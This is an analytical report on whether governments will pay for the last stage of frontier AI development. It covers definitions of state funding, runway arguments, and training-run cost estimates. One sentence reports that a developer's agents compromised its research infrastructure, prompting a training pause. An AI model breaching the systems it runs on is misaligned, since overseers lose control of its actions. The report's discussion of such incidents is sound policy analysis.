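# Will governments pay for the final stage of frontier AI development?

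## What counts as state funding, and what the final stage is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Private companies build them today with money from investors, lenders and customers. Some writers expect this to change before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Some of them think the last step will cost more than private investors can pay. Others think governments will step in for security reasons, whatever the cost. Whether either group is right depends a good deal on what "state funding" and "final stage" mean, and writers on the subject use both phrases loosely.

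### Who builds frontier AI, and where the money goes

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI account for much of frontier AI development. Their main input is compute, the computing capacity used to build or run AI. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives estimates of all five developers' compute in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. At the end of 2025, the middle estimates ranged from 615,000 for SpaceXAI to 1.74 million for OpenAI. OpenAI's chips drew about 1.9 gigawatts, enough to power roughly 1.5 million American homes, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier.

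OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. By Epoch AI's count, five large companies (those four and Meta) held 71% of the AI compute it could track at the end of 2025. So one company often develops a model on chips that another company bought, and a government could fund either.

A training run is the continuous computation, usually lasting weeks or months, that produces a model. Its size is measured in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert that number into money. They divide it by the operations a chip performs in an hour, which is its peak hourly speed times the share of that speed it reaches in practice. Then they multiply the resulting chip-hours by an hourly price. At the midpoints of their assumed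 ranges, 25% of peak speed and $2.25 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations on chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second needs about 112 million chip-hours and costs about $250 million.

That sum covers only the run that yields the finished model. Before it, developers pay for smaller-scale experiments, artificial training data and models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went to the final runs behind its released models. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the share was about 23% and 12%. Final runs accounted for less than a quarter of the spending at all three companies, though the sample is small and the error bars are wide.

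Hardware is the biggest cost in the whole process. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that computing hardware made up 47–64% of the cost of developing several models, including experiments, while research staff (including their shares in the company) made up 29–49% and energy only 2–6%. Those models are older, but more recent accounts look similar. Epoch AI estimates that $6.8 billion of Anthropic's $9.7 billion of costs in 2025 went on compute, a figure it calls somewhat speculative because it comes from press reports. Some of that compute served customers rather than going into new models. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, with servers making up 60% of the total cost of ownership. Electricity is a small part of the cost, but a site without enough of it cannot run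 its chips.

### Five things a state can do to a developer

A state can pay for a developer's work, own the company, buy its products, direct its work, or restrict it. Press coverage often conflates these, but each can happen without the others.

India gives domestic developers public money and access to compute through its IndiaAI Mission, according to *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026). When Kalash wrote, press reports mentioned a government stake in one of these developers, Sarvam AI, only as a possibility.

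A government could own part of an AI company without paying for it. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated the idea in mid-2026 that leading AI companies should each give 5% of their shares to a US sovereign fund. Owning shares also doesn't have to give a government any say in the work. Observer's *Nvidia’s Governance Gaps Show Why Critical Tech Companies Need a National Security* (2026) points out that the US government's 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel came with no board seat and no right to information, and that the government agreed to vote with the board.

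Anthropic's work for the US government is an example of buying. Anthropic supplied its Claude models for classified use but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government bought on Anthropic's terms until the Pentagon objected to them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts that dispute and gives examples of the other two roles. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents prioritise defence orders, to make developers of powerful models hand over safety-test results. This was a mild form of direction and involved neither payment nor shares. In 2026 the government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had already judged ready for release, without needing to own any of Anthropic.

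From here on, "state funding" means only that a government pays for the development work itself. Buying a company's products does not count, but the two can be hard to separate because a company can spend a customer's money on research. The hypothetical cases below address this difficulty.

### Three readings of "final stage"

On one reading, the final stage is the last large engineering effort. Researchers know roughly what remains to be done, and it is expensive because it requires data centres, chips, staff and years of organised work. Levin and Maas call the period in which this becomes true the "runway". People who propose a Manhattan Project for AI usually have something like this in mind. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a similar scenario, in which the US government gathers AGI development into a single project under its control.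 The relevant cost is then the budget of the whole programme.

On a narrower reading, the final stage is the largest training run before AGI. The advantage of this definition is that a run has a start date, an end date and a price. But a final run is a small part of what a model costs to develop, so a government could pay for the whole run and still fund little of the total. The largest run also may not produce the leading model. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI trained GPT-5, the stronger model, with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. Developing GPT-5 probably still took more compute in total, including experiments.

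The last reading is that the final stage is the period when AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. Anthropic published an essay in June 2026 on how models are getting closer to improving themselves without human intervention, which The Cairo Review lists among the pressures towards state control. The period may have no clear beginning, so a company could be some way into it, on its own money, before a government noticed or outsiders agreed that it had started. If machines replaced much of the research staff, compute would probably make up an even larger share of the costs.

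Who pays can differ between the three definitions of the final stage, as an invented budget shows. Suppose the last engineering effort takes three years and costs $100 billion. The final year costs $30 billion, including $10 billion for the largest training run, and is the only year in which AI systems do most of the research. A government that pays only for that run has funded all of the largest run, a third of the automated-research period and a tenth of the engineering effort. If it also pays for another $10 billion of the final year's work, it has funded two thirds of the automated-research period and a fifth of the engineering effort. In either case, the prediction that "governments will pay for the final stage" could be right or wrong, depending on the definition.

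### A working test

In this report, development counts as state-funded if public money covers more than half the cost of building the leading system at the stage in question. This test does not come from any of the authors discussed.

"Building" includes research compute, staff, data and the final training run. It excludes inference, which is running finished models for customers. If a developer rents its chips, the rent counts but the cloud company's capital expenditure does not, because including both would count the same chips twice. A public subsidy for a data centre therefore counts to the extent that it reduces what the developer pays for compute.

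The 50% threshold is a convention. A government that covered 30% of the cost might still be the one investor the project could not do without. But a majority threshold is easy to state, and it is demanding at present prices. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and that its compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between R&D and inference. If the split were the same in 2026, R&D compute alone would cost about $25 billion. Public money would have to cover more than $12.5 billion of that, plus half of the staff costs, at this one company.

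Five hypothetical cases show where the line falls.

If a developer gives the state some of its shares for free, the development is not state-funded, because the state has paid nothing. This is true whether the stake is 5% or 51%. Any later dividends would flow from the company to the public.

A loan guarantee is harder to classify. Suppose a developer needs $60 billion and borrows $40 billion of it from private lenders, and the government promises to repay them if the developer cannot. As long as the developer keeps up its payments, the money is private and the development fails the test. But lenders charge less for a guaranteed loan, and if the guarantee cuts the interest rate by two percentage points, the public is in effect contributing $0.8 billion a year. If the developer then defaults and the government repays the whole $40 billion, public money has covered two thirds of the cost, and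 a project that began as private counts as state-funded after all. The US government used guarantees of this kind to rescue the carmaker Chrysler in 1979, and TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization* (2026) classes that rescue as support without formal ownership. The test is weak here because it measures only who provides the money, while the state may be carrying most of the risk from the first day.

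When the armed forces buy a finished model at the market price, they are an ordinary customer, and the purchase does not count as state funding of development, however large it is. Money counts if the contract pays for research on a system that does not exist yet. Many real contracts would mix the two, with the government overpaying for a current product and the developer using the excess to build the next one. The part above the market price should then count, though outsiders would struggle to work out how much that is.

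A sovereign wealth fund, which invests a state's money, might join a funding round as a minority investor. Its investment counts as state funding because the money is public, even though the fund seeks a return. If the fund puts in $10 billion of a $60 billion round and the company spends the full $60 billion on development, the public share is about 17%, well short of half. Several such funds together could reach half. If the fund buys its shares from an early investor, the company receives nothing and the public contribution is zero.

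Finally, a government might compel a company to serve the military. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that the Defense Production Act lets the executive oblige companies to accept contracts that it considers necessary for national defence. She adds that the power to control the distribution of materials and services might let it take so much of the available compute that nobody else could carry out a frontier training run. That would be close to nationalisation without a transfer of ownership, although whether the law allows this is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Compulsion does not determine whether the development is state-funded. It is state-funded if the government pays most of the bill for the next system, and private if the company does the compelled work at its own expense or sells a finished product at the usual price.

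### Soft nationalisation, and whether it has "already begun"

Nationalisation ordinarily means transferring a company or its assets to state ownership. Soft nationalisation is a looser term for growing state control over AI companies through contracts, rules, ownership stakes and pressure, while the companies remain mostly privately owned. On this view, governments want particular things, such as early access to new models, protection against theft and a say over military use, and can get them without the cost and lawsuits of a takeover. This assumes that their aims stay limited, but a government that came to believe AI would decide its country's survival might not stop at partial control.

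The Cairo Review describes the likely American path as a staged escalation. The first stage is visibility, through reporting rules and tests of new models. The second is conditional permission, in which officials have a say over some training runs and releases. The third is operational integration, through classified development work, reliance on defence contracts, and priority access to hardware and power. Outright takeover becomes a serious option only if all this fails or there is a crisis. In its account, soft nationalisation is "already underway", and the contest is more over authority than ownership. Very little of this path involves public money, so a state could go a long way down it while investors kept paying for nearly everything.

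Kalash argues more broadly in his July 2026 essay that nationalisation usually begins with measures less dramatic than a seizure: subsidies, compute allocation, state shareholdings, public wealth funds, companies' reliance on government orders, export controls, and national security vetoes. He concludes that if all of these count, the process "has already begun" for AI. As evidence he cites the reported talks about a stake in OpenAI, the Intel stake, revenue-sharing on chip exports, India's programme, and state-backed building in Europe, the Gulf and China.

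He thinks AI companies may come to welcome some of this. A state holding of 1, 2 or 5% could serve as political insurance, since giving up a little equity may be cheaper than facing punitive regulation or a forced break-up. But he worries that a government that is a shareholder, customer and regulator at once may go easy on the company, and that a stake could turn into a back-door bailout. So he wants a separate fund to hold any shares, with its voting rights capped or suspended, no special power over models' outputs, and no automatic rescue for the company. If the state provides money or compute, he wants it to negotiate something in return, such as warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price) or a share of revenue.

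Much of the argument about bargains and conflicts of interest holds whatever one calls the process, but the claim that nationalisation has begun depends on Kalash's definition, which is wide enough to cover almost any industry with export controls and defence contracts. The passive shareholding he recommends, with few votes and no command over the work, is about as far from a state-run company as state ownership can get. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) does apply the word to minority stakes. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, written a month after Kalash's essay, treat nationalisation as a step the government has yet to take, and they are right about both companies on the ordinary meaning of the word.

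The claim is weaker when it is about funding. Of the seven things on Kalash's list, subsidies and the allocation of compute most plainly put public resources into development. Stakes and wealth funds do so only when the state buys new shares, and procurement does so only when the contract pays for research. Export controls and vetoes provide no resources. The revenue-sharing arrangement brings money to the state instead. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* describes a January 2026 rule that gives the US government a share of the proceeds from certain AI chip sales to China. India's programme is the clearest case of a state paying for the work itself, but the companies it supports are not building the leading system.

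## The argument that the last step needs a state-sized project

The developers that India supports are some way behind the leaders. An early argument for expecting public money at the front of the field comes from Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*. They wrote shortly after the arrival of GPT-3, a language model that took an estimated $12 million of compute to train, and they wanted to know how anyone could tell when AGI was one Manhattan Project away. Their argument has four premises:

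1. At some point researchers will have made the key theoretical breakthroughs, and AGI research will reach the runway.
2. On the runway, money buys speed. A massive project could finish in a few years what would otherwise take a decade or more.
3. Such a project would need 10 to 100 times the resources of existing ones, which is "effectively beyond the means of the private sector" and possible only for a few rich states.
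4. Governments will see the opportunity and the prize, which could be geopolitical dominance, and at least one of them will start a sprint project.

If all four are true, governments will pay for the final stage, meaning the last large engineering effort. Levin and Maas are more cautious. They call a runway plausible and ask for research into how to recognise one. Their premises also support only the weaker claim that a government could make AGI arrive sooner by spending more, not that the last step needs a state. Private companies might still get there later on smaller budgets. So the argument works only if private money runs out or some government is unwilling to wait.

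### Surface area

Levin and Maas argue that a large budget helps only when a problem has enough "surface area", meaning that researchers can split it into parts for many people and machines to work on at once. In 1932, they argue, the US government could have spent 0.4%, 4% or even 40% of GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not have had a working bomb by 1935, because the basic science was too immature. Nobody had yet broken the problem down into enrichment, metallurgy, explosive lenses and so on, so nobody could have said what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists had identified these parts, and separate teams could work on them at the same time.

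AGI research had almost no surface area before Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, because nobody had properly formulated the problem. At the opposite extreme, all the scientific questions have been answered and only engineering remains. The runway begins between these extremes, when a budget like the Manhattan Project's would produce AGI within several years.

Levin and Maas base their estimate of a sprint project's size on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. By their figures, each cost about 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, equivalent to roughly $80 billion a year when they wrote. Scientific projects with less strategic urgency cost far less. The ITER fusion reactor, for example, costs just under $2 billion a year, shared among several countries. A sprint could consist of hidden support for private companies, with the work spread over many sites, rather than a secret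 laboratory in the desert.

### Runway ahead, runway already reached, or no runway

Levin and Maas thought AI research had most likely not yet reached the "runway", the point at which a government sprint could succeed. Researchers might still have to discover basic components of human-level thought that larger versions of existing models wouldn't supply. In that case, a government that began a sprint now would waste most of its money. It would do better to fund basic research, which is comparatively cheap. Large public spending would come later and rise rather suddenly.

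It was also possible that the field had already reached the final stage in 2020, and that adding parameters, data and compute to a system like GPT-3 would be enough to complete it. In that case, a government could have overtaken OpenAI by outspending it, and either no government had noticed this or one had started in secret. A state has the most to gain from paying in this scenario, but private investors would also find it attractive because the method already works and most of the scientific risk is gone.

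There may also be no runway. In that case, progress would continue at its usual rate until a single discovery, perhaps in mathematics or neuroscience, made AGI possible on existing hardware at almost no extra cost. A government could not deliberately fund that discovery without knowing where to look, and little would be left to pay for afterwards. The hardware would belong to whoever had bought it for other reasons, at present mostly large technology companies.

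Levin and Maas would be surprised if the last step didn't need large-scale engineering, because the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project and the big physics instruments all did. This is weak evidence, because those projects were chosen for being large engineering efforts and so can't show how often a major technology needs one. The three scenarios also leave out the possibility that private companies enter the runway first and reach the end of it with their own money. That possibility looks more important now than it did in 2020.

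### Six signs of a runway

Levin and Maas name six signs that a runway is near. The scores in the table are judgements based on evidence from 2025 and 2026.

| Sign | What would count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmapped sub-problems | A list of tasks that would together produce AGI | Weak |
| Known relation of inputs to results | A reliable estimate of how performance rises with compute, data and training time | Partial |
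| Capital intensity | Progress that depends more on hardware and software than on rare talent | Strong |
| Parallel approaches | Several possible ways round each obstacle at the same time | Fairly strong |
| Fast feedback | Quick tests of whether an idea works | Strong for coding and mathematics, weaker elsewhere |
| Behaviour of key actors | Labs that suddenly seek far more money, governments that turn nationalistic or secretive | Strong for companies, partial for governments |

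The roadmap is the most important of these and the hardest to find. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. The company says it has met its earlier goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is more of a plan than Levin and Maas could find in 2020, when even OpenAI avoided strong public claims that its methods would scale to AGI. But a date for building a research tool doesn't identify the problems that remain, and OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full self-improvement. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) think AI research agents may stay weak at the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new environments, and at vaguer abilities such as research taste.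 It's hard to see how anyone would turn research taste into a set of engineering tasks.

Researchers know much more about how inputs relate to results. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, which rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute across many orders of magnitude. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the slope at about 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm, so ten times the compute adds about 15 points (6.5 × 2.3). For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, although better algorithms account for part of that gap.

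A government could plan a budget from a curve like this, but it wouldn't know how far along the curve to go, since nobody knows what AGI would score. The relation is also less clear for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training by trial and reward, because most of its scaling laws are unpublished. Developers don't always follow the curve either, and OpenAI raised training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT until GPT-5 broke the pattern, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t*.

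The evidence on capital intensity is stronger. Hardware was already the largest cost of development, and developers can now also buy some of their research labour in the form of AI agents. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. OpenAI counts 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in its research organisation. But a day of agent work isn't equivalent to a day of a researcher's work. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of the agents' successes involved at least one human intervention.

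As for parallel approaches, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows four companies within 25 points of each other in March 2026 on the Arena leaderboard, which rates models by human votes. This suggests that progress doesn't depend on one team, but the four may be following much the same approach, and one obstacle could then stop them all. Better evidence comes from OpenAI, which restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons in August 2026. Over the following week, the chips it allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59%, but work on other models expanded enough to offset about 85% of the fall. Researchers apparently had plenty of other experiments ready to run.

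Feedback is fast where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* gives the speed of research on algorithms and later-stage training as one reason not to expect training runs to get longer, because a developer that ties up its chips for too long falls behind. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely, at least in the near term, in software, mathematics and other easily checked work than in messier fields. If AGI also requires abilities that show up only over months of practice in the physical world, more money won't shorten that time.

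### What private spending showed in 2020, and what it shows now

Levin and Maas relied most on the behaviour of companies and governments to judge where the field stood. In 2020 no AI lab had multibillion-dollar annual funding. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI, spread over several years. Yet five technology companies each had R&D budgets above $10 billion a year. Levin and Maas reasoned that these companies would have been investing far more if any lab could have made a convincing case that AGI was within sprinting distance. No government showed signs of a sprint either, so they concluded that the field probably hadn't reached the runway.

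AI spending has now reached the billions whose absence was taken as evidence against a runway, so by the same reasoning it must be some evidence for one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's $50 billion compute commitment for 2026 is roughly triple its 2025 budget, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts AI capital expenditure at close to $1 trillion a year.

Heavy spending is weaker evidence of a runway when something else could also explain it. For example, using invented numbers, someone might start out 20% confident that the field is on the runway. In 2020 AI labs had little to sell, so heavy spending might have had a 90% chance of happening if there was a runway and only a 10% chance if there wasn't. Seeing it would have raised that person's confidence to about 69%. Now that AI products have many paying customers, the chance of heavy spending without a runway might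 be 60%. If the other numbers stay the same, seeing heavy spending would raise the person's confidence from 20% to only about 27%.

Some evidence supports the commercial explanation. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic sought more compute because demand for its models was growing rapidly, and that SpaceX has started renting some of its capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google. A company that believed its own chips were a few years away from producing AGI would have a strong reason not to rent them to rivals, unless it badly needed the income.

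On either explanation, private companies moved before states did. Levin and Maas's reasoning implies that they would, since they expected Silicon Valley to invest heavily once a lab could show that AGI was close. They also claim that the cost is beyond private means. Both can be true only if companies start the final stage and then run out of money.

Levin and Maas's two measures of a sprint, $80 billion a year and "10 to 100 times existing projects", were roughly equal in 2020, but private budgets have since grown so much that they no longer match. OpenAI's R&D compute alone may now cost about $25 billion a year. Ten times that is $250 billion, close to what Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculate for a project with the same share of the US economy as NASA at the peak of Apollo. A hundred times is $2.5 trillion, or about 8% of US GDP. The original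 $80 billion would pay for about three times the research compute of one company, a much smaller increase than Levin and Maas had in mind.

Governments have given weaker signals. Berg and Ho point out that in November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project its top recommendation. But the recommendation doesn't commit anyone to a budget, and governments have many reasons besides a runway to become more nationalistic about AI.

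### Work that has to happen in order

Some work in frontier AI development can't start until other work has finished. For example, developers run smaller experiments before a large training run, which Epoch AI says are often called "derisking runs". A rich developer can run many experiments of the same size at once, but it may need the results before it can sensibly design the next size up. Berg and Ho call such delays "serial time bottlenecks" and think they may partly explain why GPT-4.5 took longer, and much more human effort, than OpenAI had expected. They estimate that a US national project could bring forward the growth of training compute by about two years. That estimate is mainly about chips and electricity, and they warn that the experiments might not keep pace.

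Sequential work sharply reduces the value of the last part of a very large budget. Suppose the remaining research would take eight years at present spending, and two of those years are trial runs that must be done one after another. If everything else speeds up in proportion to spending, ten times the money shrinks the other six years to 0.6, and the whole project takes 2.6 years. A hundred times the money cuts the total to just under 2.1 years. Going from ten to a hundred times adds 90 times present spending and saves about half a year.

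Amdahl's law, from computer science, says that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how fast the whole can go. Anthropic says it has run into an example. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint as Claude generates more of the company's code. A state could hire more reviewers, but it would have to find people who understood the work.

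It is also generous to assume that the rest of the imagined project's research would speed up in proportion to spending. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) model the rate at which algorithms improve as θ × A^φ × F^λ, where A is the quality of existing algorithms, F is research effort (labour and compute combined), and θ is a scale factor. The exponent φ captures whether improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms get better. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. If λ were 0.5, a hundredfold increase in effort would make progress only ten times as fast.

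Safety work can cause delays too. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, after its agents compromised its research infrastructure. It used the time to strengthen its controls. A state project that was serious about controlling its systems would have to pause training like this, whatever its budget.

### If AI systems take over research

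AI systems that do research might loosen some of these limits, because a developer could add researchers by adding chips. This could make the last step cheaper or more expensive, depending on whether research labour can replace compute. If it can, a company might reach AGI on its existing hardware by using thousands of automated researchers to choose better and smaller experiments. Otherwise, the automated researchers would spend their time waiting for experiments, and the project would need even more capital.

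Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this with data on staff, wages and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which describes how far firms switch between labour and compute when their relative prices change. The two are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one holds back the other.

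Their simpler model gave 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. Their other model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, so each experiment gets more expensive as those models grow. This gave −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all. They had only 27 observations and had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. They don't claim to know which model is right.

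In the model with near-frontier experiments, the number of experiments is research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a factor for how well small experiments predict large ones. If a government sprint project multiplied both kinds of compute by 100, researchers could therefore run bigger experiments but no more of them. To run more, the project would have to put a larger share of its chips into research or learn to extrapolate from smaller tests.

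Other writers also disagree on this point. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an argument from Epoch AI that uses an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing. According to Epoch AI, that is already low enough for an acceleration driven by software alone to fizzle out. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is more optimistic that feedback from automated research can overcome diminishing returns. Manufacturing is only loosely comparable to AI research, and there is too little direct evidence from AI labs to settle the disagreement.

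Cunningham and colleagues ask how much AI would have to help with research for progress to keep accelerating without growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. In their calculation, this requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1. The first is the return to research effort, which they put at about 1. The second is the proportional increase in research effort from each additional point on the Epoch index, for which there is almost no direct evidence. The third is the number of index points gained from each unit increase in the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, which is 6.5. Each index point therefore has to increase research effort by at least 15% (1 ÷ 6.5).

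Anthropic staff reported a fourfold speed-up from Claude, after a rise of 16 points since early 2025. That is about 9% per point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very probably overestimated the speed-up. This rough calculation suggests that AI progress still depends on growing inputs, which someone has to pay for, and it supports Levin and Maas's view that the last stretch will be expensive. But Cunningham and colleagues also think the percentage is rising. If it passed 15%, a company could accelerate for a while without new money from investors or governments, until a shortage of compute or data slowed it down.

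### Why governments might change course suddenly

Levin and Maas base their premise about governments on a change in incentives. While AGI looks distant, a government gains little by abandoning international cooperation on AI, perhaps somewhat better tools for cyberwarfare, because no amount of money would get it to AGI quickly. Once researchers have a roadmap, enough money would. Policy could then change very quickly, even if most of the science had advanced slowly.

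At that point, they argue, two governments face a one-off prisoner's dilemma in which each must decide whether to sprint or hold back. Both would rather hold back together than race. But if the rival holds back, a government that sprints wins a decisive advantage, and if the rival sprints, sprinting is the only way to avoid losing. Each therefore does better by sprinting whatever the other does, so they end up racing. A government may even start before it's sure the runway exists, reasoning that "if we can sprint to AGI, so can the other side". This can happen even if neither government seeks dominance.

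The argument holds only if governments understand the science well but know little about each other's projects. If only one government recognised the runway, there would be a sprint but no dilemma. If both could quickly detect a rival's sprint, each could hold back and start only when the other did. Levin and Maas weaken their own case when they argue that nobody had begun a sprint by 2020. They say that a secret American or Chinese project would probably have caused persistent rumours, but such rumours would also give a rival some warning.

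Governments may also understand the science less well now than the argument requires, because much of the evidence is inside companies. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much developers spend on running AI systems for their own research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) raises a theoretical difficulty. It compares the strength of the feedback from AI into AI research with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the ratio of the first to the second is above one, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. The ratio can pass one before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can also be rapid while it's below one. Two governments looking at the same benchmarks could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the runway had begun.

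A mistaken sprint is therefore quite possible. Levin and Maas accept this and say that even if nine sprints out of ten were premature, the tenth would make the subject worth studying. Premature sprints also matter to the question of who pays, because a government that sprinted too early would spend an enormous amount on AI without paying for the final stage.

The two governments may also want different things. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* discusses a scenario in which China accepts joint regulation with the United States partly because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie. Neither side trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. Whether it does again depends on what each can see.

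The change could also be gradual. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects scientists, executives and officials to reach a consensus as results come in, and the government to act only after that. This would give private companies more time to raise money and build before any state decided to act.

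## What the final stage might cost, and whether private investors can pay

How far companies could get in that time depends on how much the final stage costs. In July 2025, Berg and Ho asked how large a training run the US government could buy if it spent the same share of the economy on AI that it once spent on its biggest technical projects.

### From a budget to a training run

At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP a year, and the same share of 2025 GDP would be about $122 billion. NASA's whole budget reached about 0.8% during the Apollo programme, or $244 billion in 2025 terms. Berg and Ho assume that the government spends the higher amount each year for three years, then multiply seven numbers to estimate how many arithmetic operations the money would buy.

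| Factor | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $244 billion | 0.8% of US GDP |
| Hardware share | 0.8 | The other fifth pays for everything except hardware |
| Three years of buying | 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² = 3.99 | A dollar buys 30% more computing speed each year |
| Speed per dollar | 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second | Nvidia's H100 chip, using 16-bit numbers |
| Length of the run | 8.64 million seconds | 100 days |
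| Utilisation | 0.4 | Share of peak speed the chips reach in practice |
| Number format | 2 | Chips work twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers |

A fifth of each year's budget goes to other things, which leaves $195 billion for hardware. Because chips improve, three years of these purchases buy as much speed as $779 billion would have bought in the first year. At 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second per dollar, that is 1.7 × 10^22 operations per second, equivalent to about 17 million H100s. At full speed, this hardware would perform 1.5 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. Multiplying by the last two factors, 0.4 and 2, gives 1.2 × 10^29.

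A budget at the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would be half the Apollo-sized one and would buy a run half as large, about 5.9 × 10^28. The technical assumptions matter more than the choice of precedent. With Denain and Wu's midpoint of 25% for utilisation and no gain from 8-bit numbers, for example, the Apollo-sized budget would buy a run of only 3.7 × 10^28. Berg and Ho also warn that such a large buyer could push up the price of chips. If prices rose by half, the same budget would buy a third fewer chips.

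### Pooling the chips that companies buy anyway

Berg and Ho's other calculation assumes no extra spending. They projected Nvidia's sales and found that American companies were already on course to spend an average of about $230 billion a year on AI hardware. If the government gathered those chips into one project, it would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s. They say these could perform about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days, but the figure would be about 1.8 × 10^29 with the utilisation and number format from their first calculation.

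Their headline figure is 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. It is also about 500 times the largest training run they knew of, which produced Grok 3, from what is now SpaceXAI.

They calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They don't expect this to delay the project, because energy companies already planned to open gas-fired plants with 8.8 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, and building enough generation might cost about $8 billion, very little compared with the cost of the chips.

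But the 7.4-gigawatt figure looks too low. The calculation seems to assume that a chip running at 40% of its peak speed draws 40% of its peak power, but chips also use a lot of power while they wait for data. According to Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, OpenAI's hardware drew about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 29 gigawatts. Even after two years of the 40% annual gains in energy efficiency that Berg and Ho expect, they would need about 15 gigawatts, and the planned gas plants would supply little more than half of that.

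The completion date has slipped too. Three years of buying had to start in 2025 to end in 2027, so a government that started in early 2027 and bought its own chips would be ready around the end of 2029. It could move faster by taking over hardware that companies already have. Berg and Ho don't predict or recommend such a project, and they assume it would have enough money and political support. They add that a war over Taiwan might both prompt a national project and cut off its supply of chips.

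### The run is cheaper than the project

In the first calculation the government spends $732 billion over three years, but the training run uses the chips for only 100 days. Renting 17 million H100s for 100 days would cost a little over $90 billion at $2.25 per chip-hour, the price in Denain and Wu's worked example. So the final stage costs about eight times as much if it means the whole engineering effort rather than the largest training run.

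Nobody could rent 17 million chips at the ordinary price unless someone else had bought them and had a use for them afterwards. Private companies can sell time on the chips to customers for years, which spreads the cost of the hardware over much more than one run. A secret government project with no customers would have to pay nearly all of the $732 billion itself.

### Nobody knows how much compute AGI needs

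Berg and Ho estimate what a budget could buy, not what AGI would require. Researchers have formulas, called scaling laws, for how a model's errors fall as it gets larger and trains on more data. But Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, explains in a 2024 interview, Filan's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, that each formula describes one design and one way of training. A new design or better data can change the formula. As with the Epoch index, nobody knows which point on a scaling curve would be AGI.

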